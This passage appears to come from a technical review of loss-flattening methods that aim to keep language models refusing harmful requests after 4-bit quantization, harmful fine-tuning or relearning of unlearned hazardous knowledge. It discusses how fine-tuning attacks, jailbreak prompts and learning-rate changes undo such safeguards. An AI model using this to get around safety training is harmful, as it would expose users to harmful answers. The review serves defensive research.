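| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.58% | 1.20% | 0.59% | 0.99% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.85% | 2.09% | 1.37% | 0.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.39% | 1.05% | 0.42% | 0.55% |

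If ShaPO-T was built on Dr.DPO for Pythia too, flattening the loss cut Pythia's ASR by about two thirds. This would be the largest effect in the study, but the detailed ablations cover only LLaMA-3-8B.

### How much flattening contributes

The cleanest comparison keeps the DPO loss fixed and changes only which weights the uphill step perturbs:

| Weights perturbed | Held-out prompts, MD-Judge | Held-out prompts, NVIDIA | Other benchmarks, MD-Judge | Other benchmarks, NVIDIA |
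|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.57% | 14.41% | 28.78% | 16.91% |
| Random selection | 26.89% | 14.34% | 28.56% | 16.87% |
| All | 25.56% | 13.03% | 26.83% | 15.12% |
| Top 1% by probe score | 27.32% | 13.91% | 26.31% | 14.12% |

Selective flattening made no clear difference on the held-out prompts. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 798 prompts, so the gap between 26.57% and 27.32% is about six answers. By the other judge's scores, selective flattening did slightly better than plain DPO. On the other benchmarks, it lowered the ASR by a modest 2.5 to 2.8 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

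Selective flattening improves on full flattening by even less, 0.5 to 1 point on the other benchmarks. In the measurement that motivated ShaPO, 1% of the neurons accounted for over 90% of the worst-case increase. If that holds, full SAM should already put most of its uphill move into those neurons, which would make the two methods nearly the same and may explain the small difference. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of neurons selected and found the lowest ASR at 1%. They used the same four benchmarks for this, so the comparison may slightly favour the 1% setting.

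Flattening made a larger relative difference to the reward-level version. Here Yang and colleagues added the reward model first and the flattening second, again with LLaMA-3-8B and MD-Judge:

| Base loss | Test prompts | Base loss alone | With reward model | With reward model and flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Held-out | 26.57% | 18.42% | 16.32% |
| DPO | Other benchmarks | 28.78% | 17.33% | 15.98% |
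| Dr.DPO | Held-out | 4.39% | 3.38% | 1.13% |
| Dr.DPO | Other benchmarks | 3.72% | 2.25% | 1.30% |

With DPO, most of the improvement came from the reward model. With Dr.DPO, flattening cut the ASR on held-out prompts by two thirds, from about 27 harmful answers to 9. This is the paper's best evidence that flattening can improve safety, though the model already gave few harmful answers without it.

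### Curvature and the "bypass boundary"

Yang and colleagues also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue for four versions of LLaMA-3-8B. Their win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-mini judged the model's answer safer.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.2 | 42.82% |
| DPO | 15.0 | 69.19% |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 82.50% |
| ShaPO-T | 6.2 | 85.45% |

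Yang and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that safety training benefits from lower curvature. But more than four fifths of the fall in the eigenvalue occurred without SAM. DPO added preference training to the base model, Dr.DPO changed the loss, and only ShaPO-T used SAM. Each change could have made the model safer for reasons unrelated to curvature.

Greater certainty alone can lower the curvature of the DPO loss, as it does for the next-token loss. The quantity inside DPO's sigmoid grows as training widens the gap between the two answers. The curvature with respect to that quantity falls from 0.25 at the start of training to about 0.05 when the quantity reaches 3. The ShaPO versions developed the widest gaps during training, so some of their lower curvature may come from learning the preferences more strongly. Eigenvalues for the four versions trained on the same DPO loss would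 have been more informative, but Yang and colleagues report only the ASR for those.

They nevertheless use the largest eigenvalue to estimate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. Suppose the gradient at the trained weights is zero and the model counts as safe while its loss is below a threshold $\tau$. A move of length $\delta$ raises the loss by at most about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\delta^2$, so the model stays safe as long as

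$$\delta\le\sqrt{\frac{2(\tau-L(w))}{\lambda_{\max}(H_S)}}$$

where $H_S$ is the Hessian for the selected weights. Yang and colleagues call this distance the bypass boundary. For a loss of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.69, which is the DPO loss before training, the boundary is 0.35 at Dr.DPO's eigenvalue and 0.44 at ShaPO-T's. The square root limits the benefit: lowering the eigenvalue by a third moves the boundary out by only 23%.

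The formula for such a boundary has two problems, apart from whether rounding error fits inside it. The derivation starts with the Hessian for all the weights but then substitutes the Hessian for the selected weights, whose largest eigenvalue can't be larger. The boundary therefore covers changes only to those 19 million weights in LLaMA-3-8B, not to the other 99.8%, most of which rounding also changes. The threshold is also a poor measure of refusal, because the DPO loss can stay low while a refusal becomes less probable.

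The word "bypass" refers to another finding by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that the weights outside ShaPO's selection also matter. After they used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic, its toxic value vectors were almost unchanged. Small changes spread across the model's layers kept it from triggering those vectors, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic output by reactivating them. If refusal training works similarly, rounding could damage it by disturbing the small changes that keep harmful value vectors inactive, and many of those changes would lie outside ShaPO's selection. Their experiment concerned toxic language in a much smaller model, so this is only a possibility.

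### Perturbing only the output layer

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM to prevent preferred answers from losing probability during DPO training. This "squeezing effect" is a particular concern for safety because it can make a model refuse less often when developers are training it to refuse.

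They trace it to the part of DPO that pushes down the rejected answer. Let $e_k$ be the component of the model's prediction error along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda_k$. Luo and colleagues show that one SAM step changes it to approximately

$$e_k\left(1-c\,[\lambda_k+r\lambda_k^2]\right)$$

where $c$ is proportional to the learning rate and $r$ to the radius. For a preferred answer $c$ is positive, so the error shrinks. For a rejected answer $c$ is negative, so the error grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. A negative $r$ slows this growth. With $c=-0.1$ and $\lambda_k=0.5$, the error grows by 5% per step without SAM and by 2.5% with $r=-1$. Standard DPO code reverses the sign of the rejected answer's loss instead of the learning rate, and an ordinary positive radius then has the same effect. The analysis assumes that only the output layer learns.

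Their method, logits-SAM, therefore perturbs only the output layer, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The best radius in their tests of dialogue and summarization was 0.0001, and a radius of 0.01 gave worse results than plain DPO. In Mistral-7B, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, an average-case measure of sharpness, fell by 11%.

Luo and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model, and measured how often it refused harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. They also combined logits-SAM with CHES, a method that discards the training pairs most likely to cause squeezing.

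| Training | Refusals on test requests |
|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 72.3% |
| DPO | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 75.4% |
| CHES | 78.5% |
| CHES with logits-SAM | 87.7% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 65 requests, so logits-SAM added three refusals with DPO and six with CHES. The refusal rate on the training requests also rose, from 77.0% to 81.4% with DPO and from 84.6% to 93.2% with CHES, which makes a real effect more likely.

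However, logits-SAM is poorly suited to preparing a model for compression because it flattens the loss only with respect to the output layer's weights. Common tools for 4-bit rounding leave that layer at 16 bits and round the layers before it.

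## Flattening the loss on harmful answers and hazardous knowledge

Developers can also target harmful answers instead of refusals, by training a model so that small weight changes don't make those answers much more likely. Researchers designed most of these methods to resist harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer or an attacker trains a finished model further on data that includes harmful answers. This fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that makes those answers more likely. Rounding and pruning aren't designed to do that, so a model that resists harmful fine-tuning may also stay safe after compression, provided that compression doesn't move the weights further than the defensive training allowed for. The direct evidence on how well these methods work after 4-bit rounding comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model.

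### Two objectives that can disagree

One objective is to minimize the drop, the most by which the harmful-answer loss can fall within a radius $\rho$:

$$D(w)=L_{\text{harmful}}(w)-\min_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L_{\text{harmful}}(w+\varepsilon)$$

The other is to maximize the floor, the lowest value the loss reaches within the radius:

$$F(w)=\min_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L_{\text{harmful}}(w+\varepsilon)$$

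SAM raises the floor if a developer applies it to $-L_{\text{harmful}}$, because the highest value of $-L_{\text{harmful}}$ within the radius is $-F(w)$.

These objectives can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each choose between a refusal and a harmful answer, and weight changes within the radius can shift the gap between the two logits by up to 2.

| | Refusal's lead in logits | Harmful-answer loss | Floor | Drop |
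|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5.01 | 3.05 | 1.96 |
| Model B | −3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Model A gives the harmful answer 0.7% of the time, or 4.7% after the worst weight change. Model B gives it 95% of the time. The worst weight change lowers the loss on the harmful answer less for B than for A, because B's loss is already near zero. Minimizing this drop alone can therefore favor a model like B, so a developer who minimizes it has to train on refusals at the same time.

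Greater confidence flattens the refusal loss but not the loss on harmful answers. If Model A's lead grew from 5 to 8, its drop would rise slightly, to 2.00. To shrink the drop without making harmful answers more likely, training has to make the gap less sensitive to weight changes. If the same weight changes could shift A's gap by only 1, its drop would be 0.99 and its floor 4.02.

For compression, the minimum loss on the harmful answer is more useful than the size of the drop in loss, because the minimum limits how likely the answer can become. A small drop is reassuring only if the loss starts high.

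### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, penalize the drop. They first fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on harmful answers and, separately, on movie reviews. The harmful answers sharply lowered the harmful-answer loss, while the reviews raised it slightly. Booster therefore adds a simulated step of harmful training to the safety objective:

$$L_{\text{refusal}}(w)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harmful}}(w)-L_{\text{harmful}}\!\left(w-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(w)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

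The single downhill step stands in for the search for the minimum, much as SAM's uphill step stands in for the search for the maximum. Each training step needs three gradients:

1. Compute the gradient of the refusal loss, $g_r$.
2. Compute the gradient of the harmful-answer loss, $g_h$, and move the weights a distance $\rho$ downhill.
3. Compute the harmful-answer gradient again there, $g_h'$, and restore the weights.
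4. Update the weights: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,[\,g_r+\lambda(g_h-g_h')\,]$.

As in SAM, the difference between the two gradients approximates the gradient of a penalty on the slope, here $\rho\|\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}\|$.

In the standard test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest movie reviews. A classifier then flagged 33.7% of the model's answers to harmful requests if its earlier safety training was ordinary, and 8.3% if that training used Booster. The protection weakened as the number of harmful examples grew. With 20% harmful examples, the figures were 61.7% and 25.5%, and with 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, they were 75.3% and 50.9%.

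The loss curves show the conflict between drop and floor in a real model. After ordinary safety training, the harmful-answer loss started high and fell steeply during fine-tuning. After Booster, it started relatively low but fell slowly, and by 2,000 steps it was well above the ordinary model's loss. The lower starting loss is worth accepting against an attacker who fine-tunes for thousands of steps. Rounding changes the weights only once and doesn't follow the gradient, so there the lower starting loss could be a disadvantage.

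The radius was hard to set. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and to the simulated step poorly imitating real fine-tuning. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additional matrices. The simulated step apparently moves only those matrices, so a radius of 0.1 isn't comparable to one measured across all the weights.

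### Antibody

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, penalize the same drop but adjust the strength of the penalty at every step. With $s$ for the gradient of the drop, they look for the update $\delta$ that is closest to the refusal gradient and still reduces the drop at a minimum rate $a_t$:

$$\min_\delta \tfrac12\|g_r-\delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s\cdot\delta\ge a_t$$

The solution is

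$$\delta=g_r+\lambda_t s,\qquad \lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{a_t-s\cdot g_r}{\|s\|^2}\right\}$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $a_t$ to $5\|s\|^2$, which is 5 when $s$ is (1, 0). With that $s$, if $g_r$ is (−2, 3), refusal training works against flatness, so $\lambda_t$ is 7. If $g_r$ is (2, 3), refusal training already helps, so $\lambda_t$ is only 3. The update is (5, 3) in both cases. If $g_r$ is (6, 3), $\lambda_t$ is zero and the update is an ordinary refusal step. Holding $\lambda_t$ constant turns the formula into Booster's, whose default weight is also 5.

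The full Antibody method has two further components. During safety training, it also lowers the refusal loss at the model weights reached by the simulated harmful step. During the customer's fine-tuning, it weights each training example in proportion to the probability of the customer's answer divided by the probability of a stock refusal. A safe model assigns a higher probability to the refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get little weight.

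Averaged over four fine-tuning tasks with Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers was 33.6% after ordinary training, 19.0% after Booster and 7.0% after Antibody. On a mathematics task, the averages over Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B were 23.5%, 11.1% and 0.9%. The ablation for Llama-2-7B on that task shows how much each component contributed:

| Components, added one at a time | Harmful answers |
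|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94% |
| Penalty on the drop, with adaptive $\lambda_t$ | 13.02% |
| Reweighting of the customer's examples | 4.44% |
| Refusal loss at the perturbed weights | 1.24% |

Flattening accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. The reweighting operates only during fine-tuning, so it can't help a model that someone compresses without further training. The refusal loss at the perturbed weights comes closest to the flatness hypothesis, but on its own it had mixed effects. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to Booster, it lowered the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from 9.1% to 5.3%, but raised the share after 2,500 examples from 44.5% to 48.5%.

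The direct evidence that the Antibody model's loss is flat comes from comparing gradient lengths before fine-tuning. Harmful examples produced shorter gradients in the Antibody model than in the ordinary one, and shorter gradients than harmless examples did. This confirms that the harmful-answer loss has a gentle slope at the trained weights, but it doesn't show how far that slope extends, which is what matters for rounding.

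### Perturbing layer outputs too

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Booster with Vaccine, an earlier defence that perturbs a model's internal activity instead of its weights. For the output $h_l$ of each attention layer, Vaccine adds a shift of fixed length in the direction that raises the safety-training loss fastest:

$$\tilde h_l=h_l+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{h_l}L_{\text{refusal}}}{\|\nabla_{h_l}L_{\text{refusal}}\|}$$

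The model then learns to refuse despite the shift. Rounding the weights also shifts layer outputs, so this kind of training might help with compression, but Akram and colleagues tested it against fine-tuning.

Akram and colleagues' models all refused every test request before fine-tuning on harmful answers. Afterwards, combining Booster and Vaccine gave the best (lowest) score from OpenAI's moderation tool, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. Booster alone still refused the most requests, at 50%, compared with 30% for Vaccine and 20% for the combination. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing layer outputs makes the content safer and perturbing weights preserves refusals.

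The data can't support that conclusion. The test used only ten requests, so 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two refusals, and a second run of the combined method kept four. The Booster penalty also had a weight of 0.001, compared with 5 in the original work. Huang and colleagues had found that even a weight of 0.1 left 25.6% of answers harmful, so the "Booster" models may have had little more than ordinary safety training.

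### Simulating a longer attack

Booster and Antibody flatten the loss over one short step, but real fine-tuning takes many. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates hundreds of steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Record the total change in its weights, $\delta$.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse both with and without that change:

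$$L(w)=\tfrac12L_{\text{refusal}}(w+\delta)+\tfrac12L_{\text{refusal}}(w)$$

The cycle runs 15 times. Unlike Booster, PATCHER keeps refusals likely at the perturbed weights and does not explicitly constrain the harmful answers. Even so, the harmful-answer loss stayed higher during the simulated attacks than after ordinary safety training.

Reusing $\delta$ for 1,000 steps saves computation but makes $\delta$ less accurate, since the model has changed by the time the later steps use it. After fine-tuning, the ASR on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% with a new $\delta$ every 200 steps, 11.0% with one every 500, and 18.2% with one every 1,000.

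The main experiments used full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, not LoRA. On AdvBench, the attack success rate (ASR) was 56.0% after ordinary safety training, 57.4% after Booster and 18.2% after PATCHER. Booster's flat region was evidently too small or covered the wrong directions. The length of the simulated attack also mattered for PATCHER, which gave little protection at 50 steps, and most of the improvement came between 50 and 300 steps.

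For compression, a developer could in principle use the weight change from rounding as $\delta$. The main experiments with PATCHER don't test this or any other form of compression.

### SAM for unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model perform as if it had never seen certain training data, such as dangerous biology or copyrighted books. It uses a forget loss, which falls as the model gets worse at predicting that data, and a retain loss, the ordinary loss on data the model should still know. The simplest forget loss is $-L_{\text{harmful}}$, computed on the text to forget instead of the harmful answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a common alternative, adapts DPO by treating the text to forget as rejected answers with no preferred ones.

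Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to the forget loss alone:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\;L_{\text{forget}}(w+\varepsilon)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

With the simplest forget loss, sharpness-aware minimization raises the lowest prediction loss on the unwanted text among nearby weights. Using it with negative preference optimization (NPO) has a similar effect, since the NPO loss also falls as the unwanted text becomes less likely. The retain loss applies only at the unperturbed weights, so the objective does not protect general ability when the weights change.

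Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions where guessing scores about 25%. They then checked how quickly the knowledge returned during fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten examples. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss: averaging it over random weight changes, penalizing the length of its gradient, penalizing its curvature, and averaging the weights from different points in training. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, so lower is better.

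| Training | After unlearning | Relearning: 20 examples, once | Relearning: 60 examples, once | Relearning: 20 examples, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| With random weight changes | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| With gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| With curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

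SAM did best in all three relearning tests, most clearly in the longest. One would expect it to beat random weight changes, the average-case method, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a damaging direction rather than a random one. The order could be different if the weights were rounded instead of fine-tuned.

On MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget Harry Potter books or BBC news articles, SAM also reduced how many facts and how much exact wording came back. Jailbreak prompts recovered much of the hazardous knowledge after plain NPO, but none when NPO was combined with SAM or with random weight changes.

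Fan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01. A radius of 0.001 helped little, and one of 0.1 interfered with unlearning. To check for flatness, they plotted the ordinary prediction loss on the forgotten data along two random directions, a tiny sample of a space with 7 billion dimensions. The surface had steep sides after plain NPO and was visibly smoother after each of the five methods.

Which weights training can change also seems to matter. SAM improved RMU, an unlearning method that updates only three layers, but RMU with SAM still resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between RMU's three layers and relearning, which can change every layer. ShaPO selects only a small set of weights, so it could have the same mismatch with rounding.

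### Can someone undo the flatness?

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten existing defences while varying the fine-tuning learning rate, and all of them failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAM's advantage over plain NPO almost disappeared. At four of the five learning rates, both versions passed 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions within 75 steps, and SAM delayed this by at most 17 steps. At the lowest rate, neither passed 60% within 510 steps, and accuracy reached 46% with SAM and 51% without it.

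Their theory helps explain why. High curvature forces an optimizer to take small steps, because larger ones overshoot. Flattening the loss removes that limit, so it may even allow faster fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues also proved that anyone who has the weights can reverse a broad class of defences that slow down training, and that the work required grows linearly with model size. They add that defences based on flattening are even easier to reverse.

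Another limitation is that training flattens only one loss on one set of examples. PATCHER's simulated attacks used data from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. After fine-tuning on other harmful examples from BeaverTails, the AdvBench ASR was 38 points lower than with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another collection, Toxic-DPO, it was only 5 points lower, at 71.4%. SAM's benefit in unlearning transferred better to other data. It still helped when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on news, mathematics problems or movie reviews instead of the forgotten data.

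Deliberate reversal matters less for compression, since most people who quantize a model only want it to use less memory. Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction between preventing accidental misuse, where slowing down fine-tuning can still be useful, and stopping a determined attacker. Their defence, SpecDef, takes the opposite approach to SAM and makes the curvature so high that fine-tuning breaks the model. They mention that quantization also broke it immediately, so curvature high enough to protect against fine-tuning can also make a model impossible to compress.

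### Unlearning after 4-bit rounding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested rounding directly in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They used gradient ascent, which trains on $-L_{\text{harmful}}$, and NPO to remove news articles and Harry Potter books from language models. With the methods also designed to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit rounding. For one version of gradient ascent on the Harry Potter data, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

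They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. To protect general ability, developers use learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or lower, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining Llama-3-8B. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.10 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.210 to 0.212. Both values round to 0.20, so rounding erases the change. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, a shift of 0.002 changes the rounded value of only about one weight in 50. The rounded model then closely resembles a rounded copy of the model before unlearning, which still has the knowledge.

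This limits what flattening can achieve. If unlearning moves the weights less than rounding does, the original weights lie within rounding distance of the unlearned ones. The forget loss is high at the original weights, so it can't be low everywhere within that distance. SAM could make the low-loss region wide enough only by also moving the weights further from where they started. The same limit applies to refusal training that starts with a model that doesn't refuse and changes its weights very little.

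Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to make larger updates to the weights. Because larger updates damage general ability, they restricted them to the parts of the model with the most influence on the data to forget. This reduced how much of the forgotten knowledge returned when the weights were rounded, but the results depended heavily on the exact training settings.

The choice of optimizer may matter as well. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) found that optimizers that use less information can make unlearning more robust to both relearning and quantization. Second-order methods estimate curvature, first-order methods such as Adam use gradients, and simpler methods use only the sign of each gradient or estimate the gradient from changes in the loss. Sophia, a second-order method, retained less of its unlearning after quantization than the other optimizers, including Adam.

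## Refining refusal with random weight perturbations, tested at 4 bits

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to flatten the safety loss of two chat models and measured how often the models gave harmful answers after 4-bit rounding. Their study is the closest to a direct test of the flatness hypothesis, although they used random weight changes, which target average-case sharpness, instead of SAM. After rounding, the refined Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 6.7% of harmful requests, compared with 9.0% without the refinement. The difference is only seven answers, and other results in the study make it doubtful that a flatter loss caused it.

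### Estimating slopes from random changes

SAM computes gradients, but zeroth-order optimization uses only values of the loss. One step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $v$, with one number per weight from a normal distribution with variance 1.
2. Compute the loss at $w+\beta v$ and at $w-\beta v$, where $\beta$ is a small constant.
3. Divide the difference by $2\beta$ to estimate the slope along $v$.
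4. Move the weights downhill along $v$, in proportion to that slope.

In symbols,

$$\hat g=\frac{L(w+\beta v)-L(w-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\hat g$$

In the earlier sharp valley example, $50a^2+2b^2$, the gradient at (0.03, 1) is (3, 4). With $\beta=0.01$ and $v=(1,1)$, the two losses are 2.1202 and 1.9802, so the slope is 7 and the estimate is (7, 7). With $v=(1,-1)$, the slope is −1 and the estimate is (−1, 1). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, but their average is exactly (3, 4).

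Over many random directions, the estimates average out to the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean loss in a neighbourhood of the weights:

$$L_\beta(w)=\mathbb{E}_v\left[L(w+\beta v)\right]\approx L(w)+\tfrac12\beta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so zeroth-order steps minimize the average-case objective and not SAM's worst case.

The penalty shrinks with the square of $\beta$. In the valley with the loss $\tfrac12(100-90b)a^2$, the smoothed loss along the floor is $\tfrac12\beta^2(100-90b)$. It slopes towards the wide end at a rate of 0.45 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 0.000045 when $\beta$ is 0.001. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.003. These have more effect than their size suggests, because the penalty adds up the curvature of billions of weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, $\beta=0.001$ moves a typical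 weight by about 0.001, but the whole set by a straight-line distance of about 90.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, proved that the method approaches the minimum with the smallest trace if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and sufficiently smooth. The number of steps in their guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of weights. They also saw the estimated trace fall while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model whose loss isn't convex, so the tendency may extend to losses the proof doesn't cover. But Liu and colleagues took only ten zeroth-order steps, far too few for the guarantee to apply.

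### The training procedure

Zeroth-order steps are noisy and make slow progress, so Liu and colleagues used them only to refine a model that had already had ordinary safety training:

1. Train the chat model for 100 ordinary gradient steps on 800 examples from CB-Safety, a safety-training dataset.
2. Score each layer by how much the safety loss rises when only that layer changes.
3. Take ten zeroth-order steps that perturb and update only the layers with the highest scores.

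They also tested a simpler version that skips the scoring and refines every layer.

The score for layer $l$ adds the effects of random noise and rounding:

$$S_l=\left[L(w+\rho v_l)-L(w)\right]+\lambda\left[L(Q_l(w))-L(w)\right]$$

Here $v_l$ is random noise in layer $l$ alone, $Q_l$ rounds only that layer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, the only one that involves rounding. The layers chosen by these scores were 12, 24, 29 and 31 in Llama-3-8B and 11, 12 and 19 in Qwen2-7B. The refinement itself uses only random noise, so it never trains the model on rounded weights.

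### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap, the average rise in the loss under random weight noise:

$$R_\beta(w)=L_\beta(w)-L(w)$$

They prove that one zeroth-order step shrinks the expected gap if ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, the loss has bounded slope and curvature, and the step is small enough. Where the gradient is zero, the ordinary loss changes only in proportion to the square of the step. The smoothed loss can still have a slope there, so it falls in proportion to the step itself. For a small enough step, the smoothed loss falls by more than the ordinary loss changes, so the gap shrinks.

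With $h$ for the bound on curvature, $M$ for the bound on slope and $n$ for the number of weights, the learning rate must satisfy

$$\eta<\frac1h\cdot\frac{\|\nabla L_\beta(w)\|^2}{\|\nabla L_\beta(w)\|^2+128\,n\beta^2M^4}$$

Nobody knows $h$ and $M$ for a real language model. If both were 1, the smoothed loss had a gradient of length 0.1 and $\beta$ were 0.001, the limit for 8 billion weights would be about 0.00000001, while the learning rates in the experiments ranged from 0.001 to 0.015. Also, 100 steps on small batches are unlikely to bring the gradient to exactly zero. The theorem shows that refinement can flatten the loss in principle, but it doesn't cover the refinement that Liu and colleagues carried out. They don't report the gap before and after refinement, which would have answered the question directly.

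### Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of 4-bit rounding. W4A16 rounds the weights to 4 bits but keeps the activations, the numbers passed between layers, at 16 bits. W4A4 rounds both. They scored answers to HarmBench requests with three methods: the benchmark's own classifier, another classifier called Llama Guard 3, and prefix matching for refusal phrases. The table shows the ASR before rounding and with W4A16.

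| Training | Before rounding, HarmBench judge | W4A16, HarmBench judge | W4A16, Llama Guard 3 | W4A16, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 10.7% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| Then refinement of all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Then refinement of selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% |

By the HarmBench judge, refining all layers removed the entire increase in ASR caused by rounding. However, ordinary safety training had already cut that increase from 10.3 points to 2.3, leaving little for refinement to remove. Safety training had also lowered the ASR after rounding from 21.0% to 9.0%.

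The percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a text benchmark with 200 standard requests, 100 that come with a background passage and 100 about copyright. Liu and colleagues left out the copyright requests, which leaves 300. On 300 requests, rounding raised the number of harmful answers from 20 to 27 for the model with ordinary training, and the model with all layers refined gave 20.

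A difference of seven answers could easily be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard error is 2.2 points, about the same as the 2.3-point difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 6.6-point improvement to a 2.0-point deterioration.

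Both models answered the same requests, though, so comparing their answers request by request would be more sensitive. The improvement would be 2.7 standard errors if refinement corrected seven answers and spoiled none, but only 1.3 if it corrected 17 and spoiled ten. Liu and colleagues report only totals, so which case applies is unknown. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons like this, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller.

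The strongest result for W4A16 comes from the check for refusal phrases, where the count fell from 41 to 25, a drop of 2.1 standard errors if the samples were independent. The model with all layers refined scored better with all three judges, but they scored the same answers, so their agreement isn't three separate pieces of evidence.

With W4A4, the pattern is different:

| Training | HarmBench judge | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
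|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary safety training | 14.7% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Then refinement of all layers | 14.0% | 19.7% | 33.3% |
| Then refinement of selected layers | 12.3% | 17.7% | 27.3% |

Refining the selected layers now gave the lowest ASR according to every judge, while refining all layers had mixed effects. The largest improvement, 7.3 points as measured by Llama Guard 3, is about 2.2 standard errors. If refinement produced a wider flat basin, one would expect the same version to do best in both tests, unless there were some reason for the order to reverse.

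### Did refinement widen the basin?

Refinement changed the models very little before rounding. Refining all layers changed perplexity from 9.4069 to 9.4067 and left the ASR the same according to all three judges.

Refinement also barely changed the results under random weight noise, the kind of change the method trains for. At the lowest noise level, refining all layers left the ASR at 7.56% by the HarmBench judge and lowered it by 0.11 points by the other two. These figures are consistent with three rounds of 300 answers. If so, 0.11 points is one answer in 900. At the next level reported, all three ASRs were identical before and after refinement. If refinement had widened the basin, the improvement should have appeared in this test first. The lack of improvement could be because the test noise was much larger than the training noise, but readers can't check this because Liu and colleagues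 don't give the units of their noise scale.

If the basin didn't widen, chance differences in rounding could explain the lower ASR. When the rounding levels are 0.10 apart, a weight that moves from 0.249 to 0.251 rounds to 0.30 instead of 0.20. Tiny changes across billions of weights therefore give the rounded model a somewhat different pattern of errors, which may happen to make it safer or less safe.

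Liu and colleagues' comparison of ways to select layers supports this explanation. Besides their own score, they tried SNIP and Wanda, two scores designed for pruning, but used them only to select layers.

| Layers refined | Harmful answers before rounding | Harmful answers with W4A16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 300 | 27 of 300 |
| All | 20 | 20 |
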